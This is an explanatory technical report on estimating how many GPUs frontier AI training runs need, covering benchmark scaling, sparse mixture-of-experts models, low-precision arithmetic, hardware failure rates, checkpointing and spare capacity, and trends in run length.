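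For the next round, in November 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a better figure of about 97% efficiency when NVIDIA went from 256 to 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin GPUs. The time for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 16 minutes to about four. This doesn't contradict CoreWeave's result, because the cluster was much smaller and each GPU still had plenty of work to process. The largest entries in the round used 10,240 GPUs, and according to NVIDIA (2026), its GB300 entry at that size had the fastest time for DeepSeek-V3.

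These efficiencies don't carry over directly to frontier runs, because the benchmark job is tiny. MLCommons (2026) set the target for DeepSeek-V3 at a validation loss of 3.6, which large models pass early in training. NVIDIA reports 6,338 tokens per second per GPU for this model on GB300s. At that speed, 2,048 GPUs would process about 4 billion tokens in 5.54 minutes, less than 1/3,000 of the tokens used to train Llama 3 405B.

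A frontier run has a larger model to divide up and, for most of its length, a larger critical batch, so it can probably use more GPUs before efficiency drops. But it has to keep them working together for much longer. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes production runs of weeks or months on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and a two-minute job barely tests reliability.

Benchmark times depend on batch size as well as hardware. HPE, a server maker, trained Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target on a single GB300 rack in 475 minutes. It cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which updates are kept small, and to 50 minutes by also using a smaller batch. Results from a series of increasingly large clusters therefore combine two losses, since GPUs in a bigger cluster may run less efficiently and the larger batch may need more text to reach the same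 quality.

At the 6,338 tokens per second per GPU that NVIDIA reports for DeepSeek-V3, 8,192 GPUs would need three and a half days to process 15.6 trillion tokens. Llama 3 405B would take longer, because it needs about nine times as many operations per token. These figures don't support NVIDIA's claim that the 8,192-GPU results prove companies can compress training runs of several months into "minutes or hours".

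### Training across several sites

The 7.2 million H100s in the earlier example have about five times the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the largest known AI data center. A developer that runs out of power or space at one site can use more chips by spreading the run over several sites, but the updates still have to happen in order and the critical batch size stays the same.

The natural way to divide the work is to give each site a full copy of the model and a share of every batch. The sites then combine their results once per update, whereas splitting individual layers between them would require many exchanges per update. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres of fibre, a delay that is negligible once in a six-second update but not hundreds of times.

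The amount of data is a bigger problem than the delay. With two sites, each has to receive about one number per parameter for every update. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, with two bytes per number, that is 810 gigabytes. A link of 1.1 terabits per second in each direction would take six seconds to transfer it, which is also how long the update itself takes. If none of the transfer could overlap with computation, utilization would halve. Keeping the added time to a tenth of the update time would then require about 11 terabits per second.

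Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site make many updates before combining the results. The sites' copies of the model then diverge between exchanges, and the model may learn less from each token. In the sizing equation, a slow link lowers u and infrequent exchanges can raise C, so adding a second site of the same size less than doubles the training speed.

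## DeepSeek-V3 and after: sparse models and low-precision arithmetic

Llama 3 405B applies all its parameters to every token, and Meta trained it in a 16-bit format. Many large models since then have been sparse, and their developers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Both changes make training cheaper, but a planner who mishandles them can get the chip count wrong by a factor of two, or of ten or more. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test case because the company published values for most of the terms in the sizing equation.

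DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, as GPT-4 is by SemiAnalysis's account. Most of its layers contain 256 experts, from which a router picks eight for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours.

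### Active parameters set the compute

The rule of six, applied to the active parameters, gives the compute, and the GPU-hours give the run length and the average rate per chip:

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 ≈ 3.29e24 FLOP

2.664e6 / 2,048 ≈ 1,301 hours, or 54 days

3.29e24 / (2.664e6 × 3,600) ≈ 343 teraFLOP/s

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0e25 FLOP, 18 times too much. Each H800 would then have averaged 6,200 teraFLOP/s, about three times its peak in FP8, the 8-bit format DeepSeek used. Anyone who knows the chips and the run length can catch the mistake this way, but a planner sizing a new cluster cannot.

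Llama 3 405B was trained on only slightly more text than DeepSeek-V3, but it took 11.6 times as much compute and 11.6 times as many GPU-hours. The chips therefore averaged almost the same speed in both runs, and DeepSeek-V3 used fewer GPU-hours entirely because it needed fewer operations.

The total parameter count still matters for memory. DeepSeek stored the parameters and their gradients in 32 bits and the optimizer's two running averages in 16 bits. That comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or about 8 terabytes in total, which would fill about 100 H800s with 80 gigabytes each. Memory therefore sets a minimum cluster size, but that minimum is far below the 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek used.

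The GPU-hours may leave out stoppages. DeepSeek gives a figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to exactly the reported total of 2.664 million, so the total looks like a measured speed multiplied by the number of tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, which also works out to 54 days with no time lost. DeepSeek says that pre-training took less than two months and needed no rollbacks, so goodput was probably at least 89%.

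After the main run, DeepSeek extended the model's context by training for 1,000 updates at 32,000 tokens of context and another 1,000 at 128,000. This stage covered about 126 billion tokens and took 119,000 GPU-hours, five times as many per token as the main run, largely because attention takes far more operations in long contexts. Estimated by the rule of six, the chips' speed would appear to have fallen to 65 teraFLOP/s each.

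### One speed, six utilization figures

At 272.8 billion tokens a day, each H800 processed about 1,540 tokens per second. The corresponding utilization depends on the operations counted and the peak rate used as the divisor. Zhao and colleagues give two rates, one counting attention only to earlier tokens and the other to the whole sequence.

| Operations counted | Operations per token | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
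|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 222 billion | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| With attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| With attention to all tokens | about 280 billion | 432 | 44% | 22% |

All six percentages describe the same training speed. DeepSeek reported the 39% and 44% figures, which are calculated against the BF16 peak even though the chips did most of the arithmetic in FP8. An MFU figure for a low-precision run therefore means little unless the developer states which peak and counting method it used.

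Attention takes a larger share of the compute here than the usual formula, from Narayanan and colleagues, predicts. With a context of 4,096 tokens and a width of 7,168, the formula adds 9.5% for attention to all tokens, but the table implies 26%. The formula applies when the attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens, are together as wide as the model, but DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads are together more than twice as wide.

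Neither peak describes the hardware limit for this run. DeepSeek kept attention, the output layer and a few small components in higher precision, because errors there do more damage. If a share f of the running time in BF16 moves to a format that is twice as fast, the speedup is

speedup = 1 / (1 − f/2)

By the counts above, attention and the output layer make up roughly 13% of the operations. FP8 could therefore make training at most about 1.8 times as fast, even if the chips always ran at their peak. The peak for this mix of precisions is about 1,750 teraFLOP/s, and DeepSeek reached 22% of it.

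Either denominator works for sizing if the utilization figure was calculated with it. The next table shows the DeepSeek-V3 run sized with the 40% MFU and 90% goodput from the first worked example, which are typical of 16-bit training.

| Parameters counted | Peak rate used | GPUs needed for 54 days |
|---|---|---|
| Active | BF16 | 1,970 |
| Active | FP8 | 985 |
| Total | BF16 | 35,700 |
| Total | FP8 | 17,900 |

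The GPU count in the first row is within 4% of the real cluster's. With the 985 GPUs in the second row, the run would take more than 100 days.

### Where sparse models lose time

DeepSeek divided the experts in each of these layers among 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each layer sends every token to the GPUs that hold its eight experts and then collects the results. This communication took about as long as the computation, so the GPUs would have computed only about half the time if the two had not overlapped.

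*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's next generation of models, has a simple formula for the network speed needed. An expert consists of three matrices that connect the model's width h to the expert's own width d, so one token takes 6 × h × d operations in the forward pass. Sending the token out in 8 bits and returning the result in 16 takes 3 × h bytes. The number of operations per byte is therefore

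6hd / 3h = 2d

DeepSeek-V3's experts have a width of 2,048, which gives 4,096 operations per byte of network traffic. An H800 with a 50-gigabyte-per-second network link could fully overlap the traffic with computation only if its experts ran at 205 teraFLOP/s or less. DeepSeek relaxed this limit by sending each token to at most four servers and forwarding it within each server over faster links.

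DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that the GPUs could compute on one part of a batch while exchanging tokens for another. Even so, communication occupied 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each GPU, or 15%. The GPUs also spent about 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second update, or roughly 10%, waiting on other pipeline stages.

Uneven expert loads also slow training. A layer finishes only when its busiest GPU does, so if the experts on one GPU receive 20% more tokens than average, the other GPUs wait. To even out the loads, DeepSeek gave each expert a bias, which it lowered after every update if the expert had received too many tokens and raised if it had received too few. Developers can also penalize imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse.

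Experts also make the matrix multiplications smaller. With eight of 256 experts chosen for each token, each expert processes one token in 32 on average. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom with the same number of experts. Groups of eight GPUs share the experts, and each GPU processes four sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time, so each expert gets about 4,096 tokens. With one sequence per GPU, each would get about 1,024. That is close to the width of roughly 900 below which memory bandwidth limits an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic.

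SK Telecom fit the four sequences in memory by recomputing all activations, and training was still faster than with less recomputation and fewer sequences. Full recomputation had slowed training of the company's previous model, A.X K1, by several tens of percent, so planners cannot assume that either choice is always faster.

Large global batches help for the same reason. DeepSeek-V3 used about 63 million tokens per update and DeepSeek-V4-Pro up to 94 million, compared with Llama 3's 16 million. Llama 3 trained on a similar amount of text, for which the fit by Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch of 36 million tokens, well below both DeepSeek figures. Either the fit is too low for models like these, or their developers accepted less progress per token to keep their chips busier.

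### What FP8 delivered

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) has one of the clearest measurements of what FP8 adds in practice. It gives the speed after each of three successive changes on H200s, which have the H100's arithmetic rates but more memory.

| Configuration | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts divided among 32 GPUs, 8 pipeline stages | 95 | – |
| Experts divided among 8 GPUs, 16 pipeline stages | 261 | 174% |
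| FP8 added | 289 | 10.6% |
| Loss calculation merged into fewer steps | 302 | 4.4% |

FP8 doubled the peak rate but made training only 10.6% faster. The speedup formula predicts that gain if the operations that moved to FP8 had taken 19% of the running time. For most of the rest, the GPUs were presumably communicating, moving data or waiting, and a faster format doesn't make any of these twice as fast. Dividing the experts among fewer GPUs helped far more, because the company's cloud network performed poorly when more GPUs had to exchange data.

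FP8 also requires extra work. An 8-bit number covers a narrow range, so the software has to scale the values to fit, and one unusually large value can make all the others less precise. DeepSeek limited this loss of precision by giving every 128 activations a separate scale. The H800's matrix units also keep only about 14 bits when they add up FP8 products, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to other units for 32-bit addition after every 128 products. Zhao and colleagues say this frequent data movement reduces efficiency and recommend that future chips do the scaling inside the matrix units, which NVIDIA's Blackwell generation does.

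DeepSeek says that FP8 "theoretically doubles" the speed of the matrix multiplications, but this refers to peak speed, and no 16-bit run of the same model exists for comparison. DeepSeek-V3's 39% of the BF16 peak is about what Meta reached with a dense 16-bit model, so FP8 may have done little more than offset the time lost to sparsity. The 10.6% from A.X K1 may be low for a cluster with a better network, where arithmetic takes a larger share of the time.

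### A plan based on DeepSeek's speed

SK Telecom sized the A.X K1 run with the same equation and estimated the speed from DeepSeek's efficiency. It assumed 384 teraFLOP/s for each of 1,024 H200s over 75 days:

1,024 × 384e12 × 75 × 86,400 ≈ 2.55e24 FLOP

Tests then showed that the cluster was slower than planned. After several days of training, SK Telecom expanded the cluster to 1,536 GPUs, and pre-training lasted about 73 days. With 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, the run took 2.0e24 FLOP. The company used nearly 50% more GPU-days than planned but got about 22% less compute.

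The average rate was about 204 teraFLOP/s, little more than half the planned rate. The token counts for the separate stages add up to 9.3 trillion, which would lower the average to 189 teraFLOP/s. The best benchmark was much higher, at 302 teraFLOP/s. Stoppages, long-context training and slower running before engineers had tuned the software could all have contributed to the gap, and the benchmark may also include attention, which the rule of six omits.

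For A.X K2, SK Telecom used 512 of NVIDIA's newer B200s for about 70 days. The next table compares the three runs, with GPU-hours for the two A.X models calculated from the number of chips and days.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | A.X K1 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 33 billion | 33 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 519 billion | 688 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 10 trillion | about 8.2 trillion |
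| Format | FP8 | FP8 | MXFP8 |
| GPUs | 2,048 H800 | 1,024, then 1,536 H200 | 512 B200 |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | about 2.7 million | about 0.86 million |
| TeraFLOP/s per GPU | 343 | about 204 | about 524 |
| Share of BF16 peak | 35% | 21% | 21% |

MXFP8 is a version of FP8 in which each block of 32 values shares a scale. The last entry uses the peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s calculated earlier for the GPUs in a GB200 rack, but a B200's exact peak depends on the server. Each B200 did about 2.6 times as much useful work per second as an H200, almost exactly the ratio of their peak rates. Utilization therefore stayed about the same, and nearly all of the improvement came from replacing the chips.

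All three rates correspond to u × g and range from 21% to 35% of the BF16 peak, a wide spread for models with such similar designs. A planner would do better to benchmark the intended model on the intended network than to use another developer's utilization figure.

### Larger models and 4-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek and NVIDIA published larger sparse models in 2026. The table applies the rule of six to four of them and shows how much using the total parameter count would overstate the compute.

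| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Compute from active parameters | Compute from total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 | 5.5e25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 | 3.2e26 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.7 billion | 120.6 billion | 25 trillion | 1.9e24 | 1.8e25 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 550 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6e24 | 6.6e25 |

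The error ranges from about a factor of 10 for the Nemotron models to 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At DeepSeek-V3's average speed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 7.9 million H800-hours, or about 3,600 H800s for 90 days. Its compute under the simple rule is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Attention or later training would only have to add 3% to exceed the threshold, so the rule isn't accurate enough to determine whether the model is above it.

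NVIDIA pre-trained both Nemotron 3 models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which every 16 values share a scale, but not every layer could use it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists the exceptions, including the last 15% of the network, the attention projections and the embeddings, which all stayed in BF16. On a chip whose FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, a model with 85% of its arithmetic in FP4 could train at most

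1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4) ≈ 2.8

times as fast as in BF16. With FP8 in the same layers, the limit would be 1.7. These limits ignore communication, which held A.X K1's gain from FP8 to far below the theoretical maximum.

Lower precision can also raise C slightly if the model learns less from each token. To measure this, NVIDIA made copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training them in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, loss falls with roughly the 0.05th power of compute, so a loss 0.3% higher would correspond to about 6% less compute. FP4 would more than make up for that if it speeds up training substantially. However, the test may understate the effect of lower precision, because the copies had already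 done most of their learning in 4 bits.

An "FP4" label on a model doesn't always mean it trained faster. DeepSeek introduced FP4 for the expert weights of DeepSeek-V4 in post-training, after the long pre-training run. Those weights are multiplied by 8-bit activations, and according to *DeepSeek-V4*, current chips do this no faster than FP8 arithmetic. The FP4 peak would therefore be the wrong value for P even for the part of training that used FP4 weights.

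For NVIDIA's next models, counting only the active parameters of the model being trained would underestimate the compute. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training each model for one trillion tokens to imitate the next-larger Nemotron 3 model, which also has to process the text, though only in a forward pass. Nemotron 3.5 Super has 12 billion active parameters, so it needs 72 billion operations per token, and its teacher, presumably Nemotron 3 Ultra, needs another 110 billion. Unless NVIDIA could reuse the teacher's stored outputs, this stage took about 2.5 times as much compute as the rule of six gives for the smaller model alone.

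## What hardware failures cost, from OPT in 2022 to Prometheus in 2026

Most of the worked examples so far use an assumed goodput of 90%. Whether that is realistic depends on how often the job stops and how much time each stoppage wastes.

A single failed chip can stop the whole training run because no chip can begin the next update until all have finished the current one. The usual remedy is to restart the whole job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Small clusters have the same problem. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 GPUs, says that one GPU failure meant restarting the entire job.

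Stoppages become more frequent as clusters grow because there are more parts to fail. If every chip is equally reliable, then

hours between interruptions = GPU-hours between interruptions / number of GPUs

so a cluster with twice as many GPUs stops twice as often. Expressing reliability in GPU-hours makes it possible to compare clusters of different sizes.

### From OPT-175B to Llama 3

Meta's records for OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, were an early public account of hardware failures in training. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the run used 992 A100s and was interrupted over 40 times in two weeks. The average time between interruptions was therefore at most 8.4 hours, or about 8,300 GPU-hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a similar rate from Meta for a 1,024-GPU job, which failed every 7.9 hours on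 average.

At OPT's rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would stop every half hour. Llama 3 did much better. Of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day snapshot, 419 were unexpected, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. These came once every

54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

or about 51,000 GPU-hours, six times the figure for OPT. Counting all 466 gives 2.8 hours and about 46,000 GPU-hours. The 47 planned stops are slightly fewer than Meta's daily maintenance would imply.

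Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, the two largest causes were failures of the GPUs and their fast links (30.1%) and of the memory attached to the GPUs (17.2%).

If Meta's effective training time stayed above 90% during the 54 days, stoppages and everything connected with them took at most 130 hours, or about 17 minutes per interruption. Planned stops probably wasted less time than that, since engineers can save the model just before halting the job.

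### How often to save the model

Frequent checkpoints reduce the training that a failure destroys, but saving can itself hold up the job. Suppose a save takes time s, the job trains for a time τ between saves, and interruptions come once every M on average. Saving then takes up a share s/τ of the time. An interruption can come at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, a share of τ/(2M). The total is

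lost share ≈ s/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term falls as τ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives s/τ² = 1/(2M), and therefore

τ = √(2 × s × M)

This is Young's rule, which John Young published in 1974. At the best interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2s/M). The approximation works when saves are much shorter than the time between interruptions.

For Llama 3's unexpected interruptions, M is about 186 minutes. If a save stopped training for one minute, the best interval would be

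√(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes

Saving would take 5.2% of the time and repeated work another 5.2%. If finding the fault and restarting took ten minutes, that would add ten of every 186 minutes, or 5.4%, and reduce goodput to about 84%. The exact interval between saves matters little, since saving twice or half as often would raise the combined 10.4% loss to only 13%.

Faster saves help more than a better schedule. The table keeps the ten-minute restart and changes only the time a save holds up training.

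| Time per save | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated work | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.4% | 84% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4.2% | 90% |
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% | 93% |

If each checkpoint save had paused training for one minute, Llama 3's effective training time would have been just under 90%, even with instant restarts. Meta reported more than 90%, so each save must have paused training for less than a minute.

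Developers achieve this by copying the model's state out of the GPUs while training continues. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ByteRobust, built by TikTok's owner. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, a standard Megatron-LM save blocked training for 13 seconds, while a ByteRobust save blocked it for 0.02 seconds. ByteRobust could save after every update and slow training by less than 1%. It also keeps backup copies on other machines in the cluster, which avoids a slow download from remote storage after a failure. It chooses those machines so that the same fault is unlikely to destroy both copies.

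Once saves are this quick, most of the remaining lost time goes to finding the fault and restarting. A crash with a clear error message takes about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace. A job that hangs without an error may take 30 minutes or more to time out. Wan and colleagues spent over an hour and a half diagnosing one such hang by hand. They needed more than eight hours of testing to find a machine whose GPU was silently producing wrong results.

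Some faults slow a job without stopping it, so they don't appear in a count of interruptions. A lockstep job runs at the pace of its slowest part. *TrainMover* cites a finding that network problems slow 40–50% of large training jobs, by 15–35% on average.

### Prometheus and clusters of 100,000 GPUs

Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio that already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings and is meant to reach about a million. Meta's October paper *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput of more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. The mean time between interruptions was about 47,000 GPU-hours during these runs. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised it to more than 54,000.

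These rates are close to Llama 3's, so Meta's newer cluster was hardly more reliable per GPU than the one it used two years earlier. But at the same rate per GPU, larger jobs are interrupted more often. With one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 28 minutes, and with one every 54,000, every 32 minutes. To reach 85% goodput at the first rate, the job could lose only about four minutes per interruption.

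*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that restarting the whole job after an interruption took up to ten minutes at this scale. Setting up the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds on 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000. The first update after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one, because the software has to compile code and load data. Requesting new machines from the company's cloud could add five minutes, which Meta largely avoided by keeping a few GPUs on standby.

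Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If each failure stopped training for ten minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes would be left for training, a goodput of 44%. The actual goodput would be lower, because this figure leaves out the time spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint.

Their 18 minutes between failures on 100,000 GPUs works out to one failure every 30,000 GPU-hours. That is worse than Prometheus achieved and much worse than Meta's own smaller job, which ran on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and 95–97% effective training time. At eight GPUs per server, the usual number for H100s, the smaller job had one interruption about every 83,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes. Either the larger cluster had less reliable parts or it failed in ways the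 smaller one did not, so scaling in proportion gives only a first estimate.

### Training on without the failed part

The copies of the model in a large cluster, called replicas, communicate only to combine their results at the end of an update. Salpekar and colleagues used this to confine a failure to one replica. When a GPU breaks, its replica goes offline and restarts while the others continue with a slightly smaller batch.

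The replica then has to catch up, because the model has changed while it was out. It copies the current parameters from healthy GPUs while they work on the next update, and contributes zeros when the replicas combine their results for that update. It then applies the same change to its parameters as every other replica, so all the copies match again without the other replicas having to wait for the download.

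In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time from 44% to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found that the changing batch size made training somewhat less steady but had no significant effect on the model's final quality. They extrapolated this from experiments on 256 GPUs, so the evidence for a full-scale run is indirect.

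A failure that stops only one replica of a few thousand GPUs wastes far fewer GPU-hours than one that stops the whole cluster, even if the repair takes just as long.

### Installed and working chips

A restarted job needs a replacement for whatever broke, so developers install more accelerators than the n in the sizing equation, which counts only those working on the run. LLM360 K2's developers kept four spare nodes in addition to the 60 in use. ByteDance keeps a proportionally smaller reserve, with four standby machines for a job on 1,024, because it sizes the reserve to cover 99% of failure events and finds additional machines when more break at once.

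*AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster reliability, models two pools of spare servers. Servers in the first stand by and can take over immediately, while those in the second run other work until the training job needs them and take longer to bring in. If both pools run out, the job stalls until repaired servers return.

Meta needs a larger reserve because the 72 GPUs in each of its newer racks operate as one unit. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report based on The Register's coverage of Meta's account, says 64 of the 72 train at any time and eight are kept as spares. It also says Prometheus confines each failure to a single replica, which may help explain how Meta reached 85%.

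Meta's engineers had analysed the same arrangement in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026). They modelled a cluster of 1,024 racks, each with 36 trays of two GPUs, and assumed that a tray fails once in 20,000 hours and takes 24 hours to repair. Each tray is then out of service 24/20,000, or 0.12%, of the time. But if a job needs all 36 trays in a rack, one broken tray makes the other 35 unusable. At any moment about 4.3% of racks would be missing a tray, and faults that affect a whole rack would add another 0.2%.

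The number of broken racks fluctuates, and a job can use racks only in certain groupings, so the best plan without spare GPUs inside the racks kept 8.6% of the racks in reserve. With eight spare GPUs in every rack, a reserve of 1.4% was enough.

| | No spares inside racks | Eight spares per rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs working in each active rack | 72 | 64 |
| Racks in reserve | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Share of all GPU time spent on productive work | 68.8% | 68.5% |
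| Speed gain from redistributing power | None | 3.4% |
| Useful output, in equivalent GPUs | 59,821 | 61,134 |

The second plan leaves more GPUs idle in total, about 12% of the cluster. It is still 2% better because the spares use little power, which lets the working GPUs run faster. Without that gain, the first plan would be slightly better. The choice therefore depends on a site's power supply as well as its failure rate.

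With eight spares per rack, the number of installed chips is the number of working chips multiplied by 72/64, or 1.125. A run that needs 36,100 working GPUs would require about 40,600 installed ones, and about 41,200 including the spare racks. Any capacity for other jobs is extra.

The 68.5% in the table counts idle spares as lost time, so it is not the g in the sizing equation. Dividing it by the share of GPUs that are working, roughly 88%, gives a goodput of about 78%. Someone who used 68.5% to calculate the number of working chips and then added spares would count the spares twice and order about 14% too many chips. The 78% comes from a model that assumes a minute to detect each fault and six minutes to restart the job, so Prometheus's measured 85% is better evidence of what a developer can now achieve.

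### Comparing published figures

Wan and colleagues at ByteDance report the highest effective training time among these runs, up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that trained a dense model with more than 70 billion parameters. They list 175 incidents, including 20 planned changes to code or data, which works out to one every 12 hours, or one per roughly 118,000 GPU-hours.

Wan and colleagues counted 38,236 explicit failures across their whole platform, which handled 778,135 training jobs in three months. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* wrongly attributes all of those failures to this run. A single job that failed that often would have stopped every 3.4 minutes and could hardly have spent 97% of its time training.

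| Run | GPUs | GPU-hours between interruptions | Reported productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 8,300 at most | – |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 51,000 (unexpected only) | more than 90% |
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | about 32,000 | about 83,000 | 95–97% |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | about 118,000 | up to 97% |
| ByteDance, sparse model | 9,600 | about 55,000 | slightly lower than the dense model |
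| Muse Wonder on Prometheus | – | 47,000 | more than 85% |

ByteDance ran both jobs on the same cluster, but the sparse model's training stopped about twice as often. It used more custom software, which led to more planned restarts and more code rollbacks. A developer trying a new design should therefore expect more stoppages than the hardware failure rate alone would predict.

The last column mixes several definitions. Meta defines Llama 3's figure as useful training time divided by elapsed time, and ByteDance uses nearly the same wording. *MoFa* (2025), a tool for predicting training times, subtracts start-up, recovery and saving, but leaves out time spent queuing for the cluster. Lee and colleagues say that a faulty host lowers goodput whether it slows or stops the job, so the Prometheus figure may include losses that others would count in utilization. ByteDance's 97% is the peak of its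 running average, which later fell slightly.

Moving from 85% to 97% would reduce the number of chips needed by an eighth, but some of that gap may come from different definitions and much of the rest from cluster size. For a run on tens of thousands of GPUs, 90% remains a reasonable assumption. For 100,000 or more, 80–85% seems safer, but only if the developer can keep most of the cluster training through a failure.

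### Whether failures limit run length

Without checkpoints, long runs would be impossible. If interruptions come at random once every M hours and each one sends the job back to the beginning, a job that needs W hours of uninterrupted training takes on average

M × (exp(W / M) − 1) hours

At Llama 3's failure rate, completing one day of training without checkpoints would take about ten months. With checkpoints, a failure in the third month destroys no more work than one on the first day, so the share of time lost doesn't depend on the length of the run if the failure rate stays constant.

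Cluster size matters much more. The next table uses the 1e26 FLOP example with its original chip counts. It assumes the Prometheus rate of one failure per 47,000 GPU-hours, the seven minutes that Quirk and colleagues allow for detection and restart, and one-second checkpoint saves at the best interval.

| Run length | Working H100s | Time between interruptions | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 18,100 | 156 minutes | 94% |
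| 90 days | 36,100 | 78 minutes | 89% |
| 45 days | 72,200 | 39 minutes | 79% |

All three runs use about the same number of GPU-hours, so each has about 1,660 interruptions, but each interruption idles four times as many GPUs on the largest cluster as on the smallest. At 79% goodput, the 45-day run would need about 82,000 H100s instead of 72,200, and that larger cluster would stop even more often. Longer runs on fewer chips therefore lose less compute to hardware failures.

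Failures and slowdowns became more frequent late in both of ByteDance's jobs. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to new code for long contexts and partly to the strain that prolonged training puts on the cluster. If machines do wear out, goodput would decline slowly during a very long run. But the developer could replace the worst machines and continue from the last checkpoint, so wear would make additional months more expensive without limiting the length of the run.

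## How long frontier runs have lasted, and why developers stop after a few months

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days, and Meta probably needed about three months for Llama 3 405B. Well-known large runs like these have been much shorter than the limit of about 8.6 months that the economic model of Sevilla and colleagues gives with its 2025 inputs. Hardware failures would not stop a developer from training for a year.

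### Are runs getting longer?

Epoch AI gathered run lengths for 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. Run length grew 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x, based on a regression of its logarithm on publication date. If that growth continues, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. Both the trend and the limit are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly sampled pairs of the two and calculated when each trend would reach its limit. The middle 90% of those dates ran from August 2025 to September 2029.

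Working backwards from May 2027 at 1.4x a year gives the run length the trend implies for earlier releases. The only figure to compare with this for the largest runs of 2026 is in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment on OpenAI's recent models, which puts outside estimates at three to four months.

| Release | Length on the trend | Reported or estimated length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 months | 3.0 to 3.3 months |
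| Llama 3 405B, July 2024 | 3.3 months | about 3 months |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 4.0 months | 3.0 to 5.4 months |
| Largest runs, November 2026 | 7.3 months | 3 to 4 months |

The first three models are reasonably close to the trend, but they may be among the 38 models used to fit it. The 2026 runs are only about half as long as the trend predicts, but that comparison is weak because gw doesn't list the estimates. The same comment includes a guess that five to six months passed between Spud, an OpenAI model from about March 2026, and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI finished the first pre-training run before starting the second, the second can't have lasted longer than that, but the two may have overlapped.

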